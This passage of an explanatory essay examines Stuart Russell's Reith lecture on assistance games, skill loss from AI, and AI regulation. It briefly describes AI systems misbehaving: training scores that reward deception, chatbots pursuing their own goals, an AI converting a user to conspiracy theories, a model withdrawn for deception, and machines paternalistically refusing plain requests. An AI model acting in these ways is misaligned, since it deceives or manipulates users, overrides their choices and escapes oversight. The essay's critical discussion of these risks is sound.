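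Russell concedes that people may not choose machines that limit their help. *If We Succeed* describes a possible future race of "lotus eaters", after the islanders in Homer's *Odyssey* who eat a plant that makes people forget about going home. The machines may offer to do less so that people keep up their strength, he writes, but "exertion is tiring". People may therefore design machines that help a little more than is good for people in the long term, a slope he calls "very slippery indeed". He told 80,000 Hours that he had no solution to the enfeeblement problem.

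The shoelaces example could also be criticized as paternalistic, meaning that it interferes with someone's choices for her own good. Parents have authority over a child who cannot yet judge for herself, and they expect to give it up. But a machine is supposed to serve the adult who asks it for help, and she has usually already judged that she wants it.

Russell could reply that the machine is applying the person's own preference about how she wants to live. That reply is convincing if she has told the machine what she prefers. For example, if someone learning French asks an assistant to stop translating for her, it is doing what she asked when it later refuses to translate. If the machine has only inferred the preference and overrules a plain request because of it, the refusal is paternalistic even if the inference is correct.

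An uncertain machine can do better by asking whether she wants the job done or wants to learn how to do it. This respects her choice but does not prevent enfeeblement, because she can ask for the finished job every time. The machine could refuse, but that is weak protection if she can always override the refusal, and if she cannot, the machine has the kind of authority Russell wants people to keep.

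Somebody also has to decide which abilities are worth keeping, since few people regret that they cannot make a flint axe. Mark Vernon, a psychotherapist who reviewed Russell's *Human Compatible* for the Church Times in 2019, complained that the book says people will need to "become good at being human" but says little about what that would involve. His main fear was that people who depend on machines will forget what being human means. He thought the science behind AI reduces intelligence to decision-making and leaves out the imagination of Jane Austen or Bach.

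The complaint is fair. Russell names some professions and calls for research, but a machine deciding when to withhold help would need a much fuller account of which human abilities matter. Vernon's account, that such intelligence comes from taking part in "life in all its fullness", would not help engineers much either.

### What experiments have found

Researchers have begun to measure how using AI affects people's skills. In the best-known study of skill loss, published in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* in 2025, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors at four Polish centres who look for adenomas, growths that can turn into bowel cancer. In late 2021 the centres introduced an AI system that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but they used it in only some examinations. The study compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the system arrived and the three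 months after. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of the 795 examinations before and 22.4 per cent of the 648 after.

Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. But Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers could not correct for, and that the study did not report how long the doctors spent looking. The larger share of men in the later group cannot explain the fall, because men have more adenomas to find.

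A Norwegian trial got a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured the share of examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among less experienced doctors, this share rose from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then fell to 36.3 per cent after the researchers removed the AI. Among experienced doctors, it stayed between 26.7 and 28.3 per cent. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than at the start.

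The Polish doctors were still using AI for other examinations when the researchers measured their unaided work, but the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once doctors stop using AI. They have little evidence for beginners, some of whom did fewer than 20 examinations in the last phase. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) concludes that the evidence of harm from reliance on AI does not establish how large or lasting the effects are.

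Russell's argument is more about people who never acquire a skill than about experts who lose one. Medical teachers call the failure to acquire a skill "never-skilling", according to *Process-Constituted Intelligence* (2026). The evidence for never-skilling is stronger than the evidence for experts losing skills because it includes randomised experiments.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) describes a study of nearly 1,000 secondary-school mathematics students in Turkey, according to Knowledge at Wharton. One group practised with an ordinary chatbot, one with an AI tutor that gave hints instead of answers, and one without AI. During practice, the chatbot raised grades by 48 per cent and the tutor by 127 per cent. When the students later had to work without AI, those who had used the chatbot scored 17 per cent lower than those who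 had practised without AI. The tutor's safeguards prevented most of this harm.

The tutor puts Russell's shoelaces example into practice, and it suggests that a machine can withhold some help and still be useful. But the researchers decided which students got the tutor. Given the choice, a student with homework due might well have picked the chatbot, as Russell fears people will.

Adults show a similar pattern. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library they had never used. In a quiz afterwards, those with an AI assistant averaged 50 per cent and those without it 67 per cent. Anthropic, the AI company behind the trial, reports that the gap was widest on finding errors in code, a skill people would need to supervise code written by a machine. The assistant did not save a significant amount of time. Engineers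 who used it to ask about concepts scored 65 per cent or more, while those who had it write the code scored below 40, according to InfoQ (2026). But the engineers chose how to use it, so the keener learners may have been the ones who asked more questions.

AI can also help people learn. Contractor and Reyes, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), found that students who had studied with AI scored about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on a test taken without it, and were still somewhat ahead a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such experiments, notes that the gains went mostly to students who asked the AI to explain things. It also describes trials with 1,222 people in which using AI harmed later performance without it, mainly among those who asked for solutions instead of hints.

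These experiments lasted from an hour to a few years, and nearly everyone in them still had a reason to be competent, such as exams to pass or patients to treat. Russell's prediction concerns people who have no such reason, and whose parents and teachers had none either. The experiments also took place in societies full of experts who could retrain anyone who fell behind. They show that doing the work for people can stop them learning, which is one step in his argument, but they can't show whether a whole civilisation would stop teaching itself.

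Scientific American's *Is AI ruining our skills?* reports a study that covers a longer period, in which accountants had used an automated system that did not use AI for more than ten years. When they lost the system, they had forgotten how to do several routine tasks, though accountants elsewhere still knew the work.

### Losing influence without losing ability

People could also lose control of their future even if they keep all their skills. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because they depend on people to function. Companies need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles, institutions have less reason to look after people, and people have less to bargain with. This could happen without any machine rebelling, if each company or government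 replaces people where machines do the job better, under pressure from rivals doing the same.

Russell describes a weakness that develops in people, who stop learning because they no longer need to, while Kulveit and colleagues describe one that develops in the relationship between people and institutions. Even a population of excellent engineers could lose its influence if nobody needed its engineering. An enfeebled population, meanwhile, could live well for a long time if its machines kept acting in its interests.

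Enfeeblement and the loss of influence could speed each other up. People who understand less about their institutions are worse at defending their interests in them, and institutions that no longer need skilled people have less reason to pay for schools. A machine that makes people tie their own shoelaces addresses only enfeeblement. To keep their influence, people would also need political rights and a share of ownership that do not depend on their being useful.

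## What critics said and whether the proposal was taken up

Few people published responses to the fourth lecture, and most reviewers wrote about the whole series or its opening. Church Times' *Radio review* (2021), for example, covers only the first lecture, and its reviewer was most struck by social media as an example of single-minded pursuit of an objective.

The clearest response to the fourth lecture came from Adrian Hilton, director of the Surrey Institute for People-Centred Artificial Intelligence, in the University of Surrey's *Firebreaks to involve human decision making are crucial to safe AI systems*. His comment is undated and refers only to "this morning's" lecture, but he criticises Russell's "three-pronged approach", which suggests he meant the fourth, where Russell set out his three principles. Hilton wanted "more robust controls", which he called firebreaks, where a machine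 would have to check with a person and challenge them to think instead of taking the easy option.

Russell's machine would also check with people, but only when it calculated that asking was worthwhile. A firebreak would stop the machine whatever it calculated, and so would still protect people if the machine's model of them was wrong. However, it would often interrupt people unnecessarily, and people who approve a hundred routine requests a day may stop reading them.

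In Prospect's essay on the whole series, published on the day of the fourth broadcast, a reviewer who had attended the first lecture asked why anyone would want a single machine for every job. The reviewer suggested that separate tools might do as well, and that a machine with every human ability might need feelings or consciousness, in which case people would owe it moral consideration. Russell's case for generality is economic, but in January 2026 he told the German business newspaper Handelsblatt (2026) that many of the promised benefits do not require general-purpose AI. His example was the specialised protein-shape prediction software that led to a Nobel Prize in 2024.

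The reviewer also quoted the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, who finds the disaster stories illogical. He argues that they assume people are clever enough to build an all-powerful machine but foolish enough to put it in charge without testing it, and that the machine is brilliant yet misunderstands what people meant. The second objection is weak, because a machine could understand what people meant and still pursue the objective it has. The objection about testing is better, although tests of a weak machine may not show what a stronger one will do.

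The reviewer doubted that three principles would be enough and noted that Asimov wrote most of his robot stories to show how his own three laws could go wrong.

### Would a machine learn evil from people?

A retired listener who had watched all four lectures raised a more basic doubt on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning. People lie, steal and cheat, so a machine that learns from their behaviour might learn to do the same. According to the post, *Help Understanding Preferences And Evil*, Russell said such a machine would not turn out evil but did not explain why.

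The machine studies behaviour without copying it, which is part of the answer. In *Human Compatible*, Russell gives the example of an official who takes bribes to pay for his children's education. A machine watching him would learn that he wants his children educated and look for a way to help that did not harm anyone else. One reply on LessWrong drew the same distinction, pointing out that people usually lie and steal to get something else they want.

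To infer what people want from what they do, the machine must also recognise their mistakes. Russell points out in *If We Succeed* that a machine that assumed people were perfectly rational would conclude that the loser of a chess game had wanted to lose. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that behaviour alone cannot settle what a person wants. The same actions fit a person who pursues her goals imperfectly and a person who always does the opposite of what she wants, and choosing the simpler explanation does not rule out the second. The machine therefore needs some assumptions about human psychology from the start.

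None of this deals with people who want others to suffer. Suppose a machine adds up everyone's gains and losses. If one man would gain 3 from an injury to his neighbour, and the neighbour would lose 10, the total would fall by 7 and the machine would not help him. But if instead twenty people would each gain 1 from watching the injury, the total would rise by 10 and the machine would help them.

The economist John Harsanyi proposed leaving out malicious preferences when adding up what people want. Russell cites him in *If We Succeed*, but lists the preferences of "evil individuals" among the problems still to be solved. Somebody would have to decide which preferences count as malicious. After finishing *Human Compatible*, the listener objected that if laws and ethics limit what a machine learns from behaviour, then behaviour is not the "ultimate source" of information, as the third principle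 claims. Russell could answer that people's laws are part of their behaviour, since he counts social structures as evidence. But the machine would still need a reason to be guided by the law against cruelty rather than by people's cruel acts.

### When people want different things

Nathan Gardels, the editor of the magazine Noema, had argued that AI cannot serve "human values" because people have never agreed on what those are. Gardels's *Human-Compatible AI* reports Russell's reply that nobody he knew in the field wanted to put a single set of values into a machine. Russell considered "putting in values" the mistake to avoid. A machine could instead learn a separate model of each person's preferences, which he thought feasible because Facebook already kept more than two billion profiles.

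As an example of how to combine these models, Russell described a machine that adds up the preferences of everyone its action affects. If the action affects only people in China, the result reflects what they want. If it affects Americans too, the machine has to make trade-offs, as the United Nations would if it made the decision.

A theorem of Harsanyi's supports adding. Suppose each person ranks gambles by expected utility, the machine does the same, they all agree on the probabilities, and the machine prefers one option to another whenever everybody does. Then the machine must be maximising a weighted sum of people's utilities:

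U = w₁U₁ + w₂U₂ + … + wₙUₙ

Neither the theorem nor people's choices determine the weights. If every number on one woman's scale were ten times larger, she would make the same choices but have ten times the influence on the sum. Comparing one person's gains with another's therefore requires a moral judgement. Russell lists this as an open problem too.

He also told Gardels that when a religious belief requires killing someone, that person's right to life outweighs it "every time". A sum can't guarantee that, because enough believers with strong enough feelings would outweigh one life. If Russell means "every time" literally, he is adding a moral rule to the sum, which is hard to distinguish from putting in a value.

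Zhi-Xuan and colleagues object to the aim of maximising humanity's combined preferences. They argue that the calculation would be impossibly large, that no company or government able to build such a machine would have an incentive to make it impartial, and that whoever built it would hold enormous power. They would prefer many AI systems, each following rules that the people it affects could agree on. For example, most users might enjoy an AI that reproduces copyrighted stories, but a fair rule might give the copyright holders a veto.

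### When preferences change

Russell leaves open whether a machine should serve a person's present or future self. He also warns in *If We Succeed* that the machine might gradually shape people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy, as propaganda does.

He and his colleagues later worked out how this could happen in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). In one example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. At first he would rate being shown one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a believer who rates each further one at +100. An AI that scores each step by what Bob wants at that moment loses 100 on the first theory and gains 100 on each later one, so over three or more steps it scores highest by converting him.

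The obvious remedy, scoring everything by Bob's original preferences, protects him if he starts out uninterested in conspiracy theories. But if he already believes them when the machine arrives, it will keep feeding them to him even if he would otherwise have grown out of them.

Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of choosing which preferences count and found flaws in all of them. Some rewarded unwanted influence, and others made the machine so cautious that it couldn't act in many situations. They suspect that no straightforward solution exists, but point out that people manage, without a theory, to help friends whose wishes change. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that a machine's success at satisfying preferences can't show whether it respected people's choices or changed what they wanted.

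### Are preferences the right target?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong thing to aim at even for one person whose wishes stay the same. People usually prefer one thing to another for reasons, such as fairness or loyalty to a friend, and a ranking of their preferences omits those reasons. Expected utility theory covers how to satisfy preferences, but not whether they are good.

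Critics also doubt that people have a complete ranking of their options. Someone choosing between teaching and law may prefer neither, even if the teacher's salary rises slightly. If she were indifferent, that small raise would be enough to make her choose teaching. Russell's assistance games can allow for people who do not know their own preferences, but in her case there may be no preference to discover.

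Defenders of complete rankings reply that she could be exploited. She might swap the teaching job for the law job, then swap that for the same teaching job at lower pay, and end up worse off. But she can avoid this by refusing anything worse than an option she has already given up. So a person or a machine can have incomplete preferences without being irrational.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose that an AI assistant should follow standards for a good assistant, negotiated by the people affected. It would admit uncertainty about what its user wants, leave hard choices to her, avoid manipulating her and refuse to harm others. The proposal deals with malicious requests more directly than Russell's first principle does, but it moves the difficulty to the negotiation, since people who disagree about values will also disagree about what a good assistant should refuse. It keeps much of Russell's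 second principle, and the assistant would still have to learn each user's preferences to help.

### What companies did instead

Air Mail reports that "no one much listened" to Russell's proposal until ChatGPT arrived. World leaders then listened to his warnings, but AI companies did not rebuild their systems as he had suggested.

AI companies first train a language model to imitate vast amounts of human writing. They then use reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a second model learns to predict which answers people will favour, and the language model is trained to produce answers that the second model scores highly. Some companies also have the model criticise and revise its own answers according to written principles. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that the people comparing answers mostly judge whether the answers are helpful, truthful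 and harmless, so the method already teaches something closer to a role than to anyone's personal preferences.

This uses part of Russell's third principle, because the model learns from human judgements, but it leaves out most of the second. During training, the predicted score works like the fixed objective in what Russell calls the standard model, and Laidlaw and colleagues warn that it can reward deception. A chatbot learns what its user wants during a conversation, but its training does not require it to treat its objective as uncertain.

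Russell raised a further objection to imitation in a 2024 talk, *AI: What If We Succeed?*, arguing that a system trained to imitate people is likely to pick up their goals and pursue them for itself. He mentioned chatbots that had tried to persuade people to marry them, "a perfectly normal human goal, but a perfectly deviant machine goal". If he is right, the LessWrong listener's fear applies better to today's language models than to the machines Russell proposed.

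Russell also admitted in the talk that assistance games were not ready to replace ChatGPT. In late 2025 he told Whitworth that he still believed in a "long, narrow, difficult technology path" to safe superintelligence, but said "it's not the path we're following" (*We could coexist with superintelligent AI. But we don't understand the risks*, Whitworth, 2025).

### Russell's forecasts

In 2021 and 2022, Russell gave no date for the arrival of general-purpose AI. He said in the third lecture that most experts thought it plausible "within the next few decades", according to *Stuart Russell’s 2021 Reith Lectures on ‘Living with Artificial Intelligence’*. In *If We Succeed*, he wrote that it was not close and that more data and computing power would probably not be enough without conceptual breakthroughs.

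By late 2025 general-purpose AI felt "quite a lot closer" to Russell, but he told Whitworth that language models might have reached a plateau because companies had run out of good training text. The plateau did not happen, and models improved quickly throughout 2026. In January 2026 he gave a 25 per cent chance that the breakthroughs needed for general-purpose AI would come before the investment bubble burst.

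He had also predicted in *If We Succeed* that within a decade the field would probably turn away from end-to-end deep learning, in which one large neural network learns the whole task from data. He expected engineers to build systems from separate parts with clear meanings, based on logic and probability, and to use neural networks mainly to interpret raw data such as images. The decade is not over, but the leading companies still build their systems around large neural networks.

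Russell told Handelsblatt that the newer reasoning models combine language models with classical algorithms that search through possible steps of thought. If so, that would be a partial move toward what he predicted. But companies get much of the improvement by training the network itself to write out its reasoning, which is still deep learning. The prediction matters for his proposal because engineers can prove things much more easily about a system made of parts they understand.

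### Incentives and regulation

According to the same summary of the series, Russell said in the fourth lecture that businesses would have a strong financial interest in following his principles, since a disaster would bring bad publicity and compensation claims. But businesses also gain from being first, so he wanted codes of conduct. He argued in *If We Succeed* that one company's failure could damage its whole industry, which should make companies favour strict standards early on.

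Competitive pressure has proved stronger than Russell hoped. He told Whitworth that the head of one AI company, whom he did not name, felt unable to slow down because rivals would overtake it. This person thought only governments could stop the race, and did not expect them to act before a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In February 2026, Russell said he believed the heads of all the main companies wanted to "disarm" but would lose their jobs if they did so alone (Bove, 2026, *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race*).

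In autumn 2026 OpenAI scrapped a model it had planned to release as GPT-6.1 Astra, after tests showed that it was deceptive and misaligned in other ways, according to The Information's *Aligning AI With Human Goals Might Be Impossible*. "I think it's about time," Russell said. The decision shows that a leading company will sometimes abandon a model after testing it, as Pinker would expect. But it was OpenAI's own choice, and a competitor could have chosen differently.

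InternetUA's *Повністю узгодити ШІ з людськими інтересами неможливо* (2026) reports that, in the same interview, Russell said he regretted introducing the term "alignment" in 2014. People take it to mean building a machine that knows exactly what they want, which he considers unattainable. This is consistent with the lecture, in which uncertainty about preferences was central. He also criticised a proposal by Anthropic's leaders to slow AI development, and called instead for governments to certify models before release, as they do airliners.

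Russell now proposes "red lines", because "safe" is hard to define for a machine with so many uses. Developers would have to prove that their systems will never do certain obviously unacceptable things, such as copying themselves without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. This is a much weaker requirement than provably beneficial AI, because a machine could respect every red line and still serve people badly. It would be easier to write into law, but developers can't yet prove even this much about a large neural network. In his 2024 talk, Russell blamed the companies for choosing a technology whose behavior they can't guarantee. He compared them to an aviation industry that breeds giant birds to carry passengers, then complains when the regulator wants proof that the birds won't eat anyone.

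Rules would also have to apply across borders. An essayist for the Association for Progressive Communications, a network that campaigns on internet policy, wrote about the whole series and thought Russell too optimistic in expecting governments to cooperate, given the rivalry between the United States and China. The essayist also noted that most poorer countries have little say. The US-China rivalry has become an argument against regulation. Russell told Whitworth that American opponents of regulation wrongly claim China has none, when China requires government testing.

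Even a worldwide agreement would not stop somebody who deliberately leaves out the safeguards. In *If We Succeed*, Russell called this person "Dr. Evil" and compared the problem to malicious software, which nobody has managed to eliminate. By 2024 he had proposed a partial answer, computer chips that run only programs that come with a mathematical proof of safety. Chips can check such proofs efficiently with a method from the 1990s. Approved software would run only on chips that make this check, so that people have a reason to switch. However, Dr. Evil could still use old chips, and the scheme would also block today's leading models, because nobody can yet write the proofs for them.
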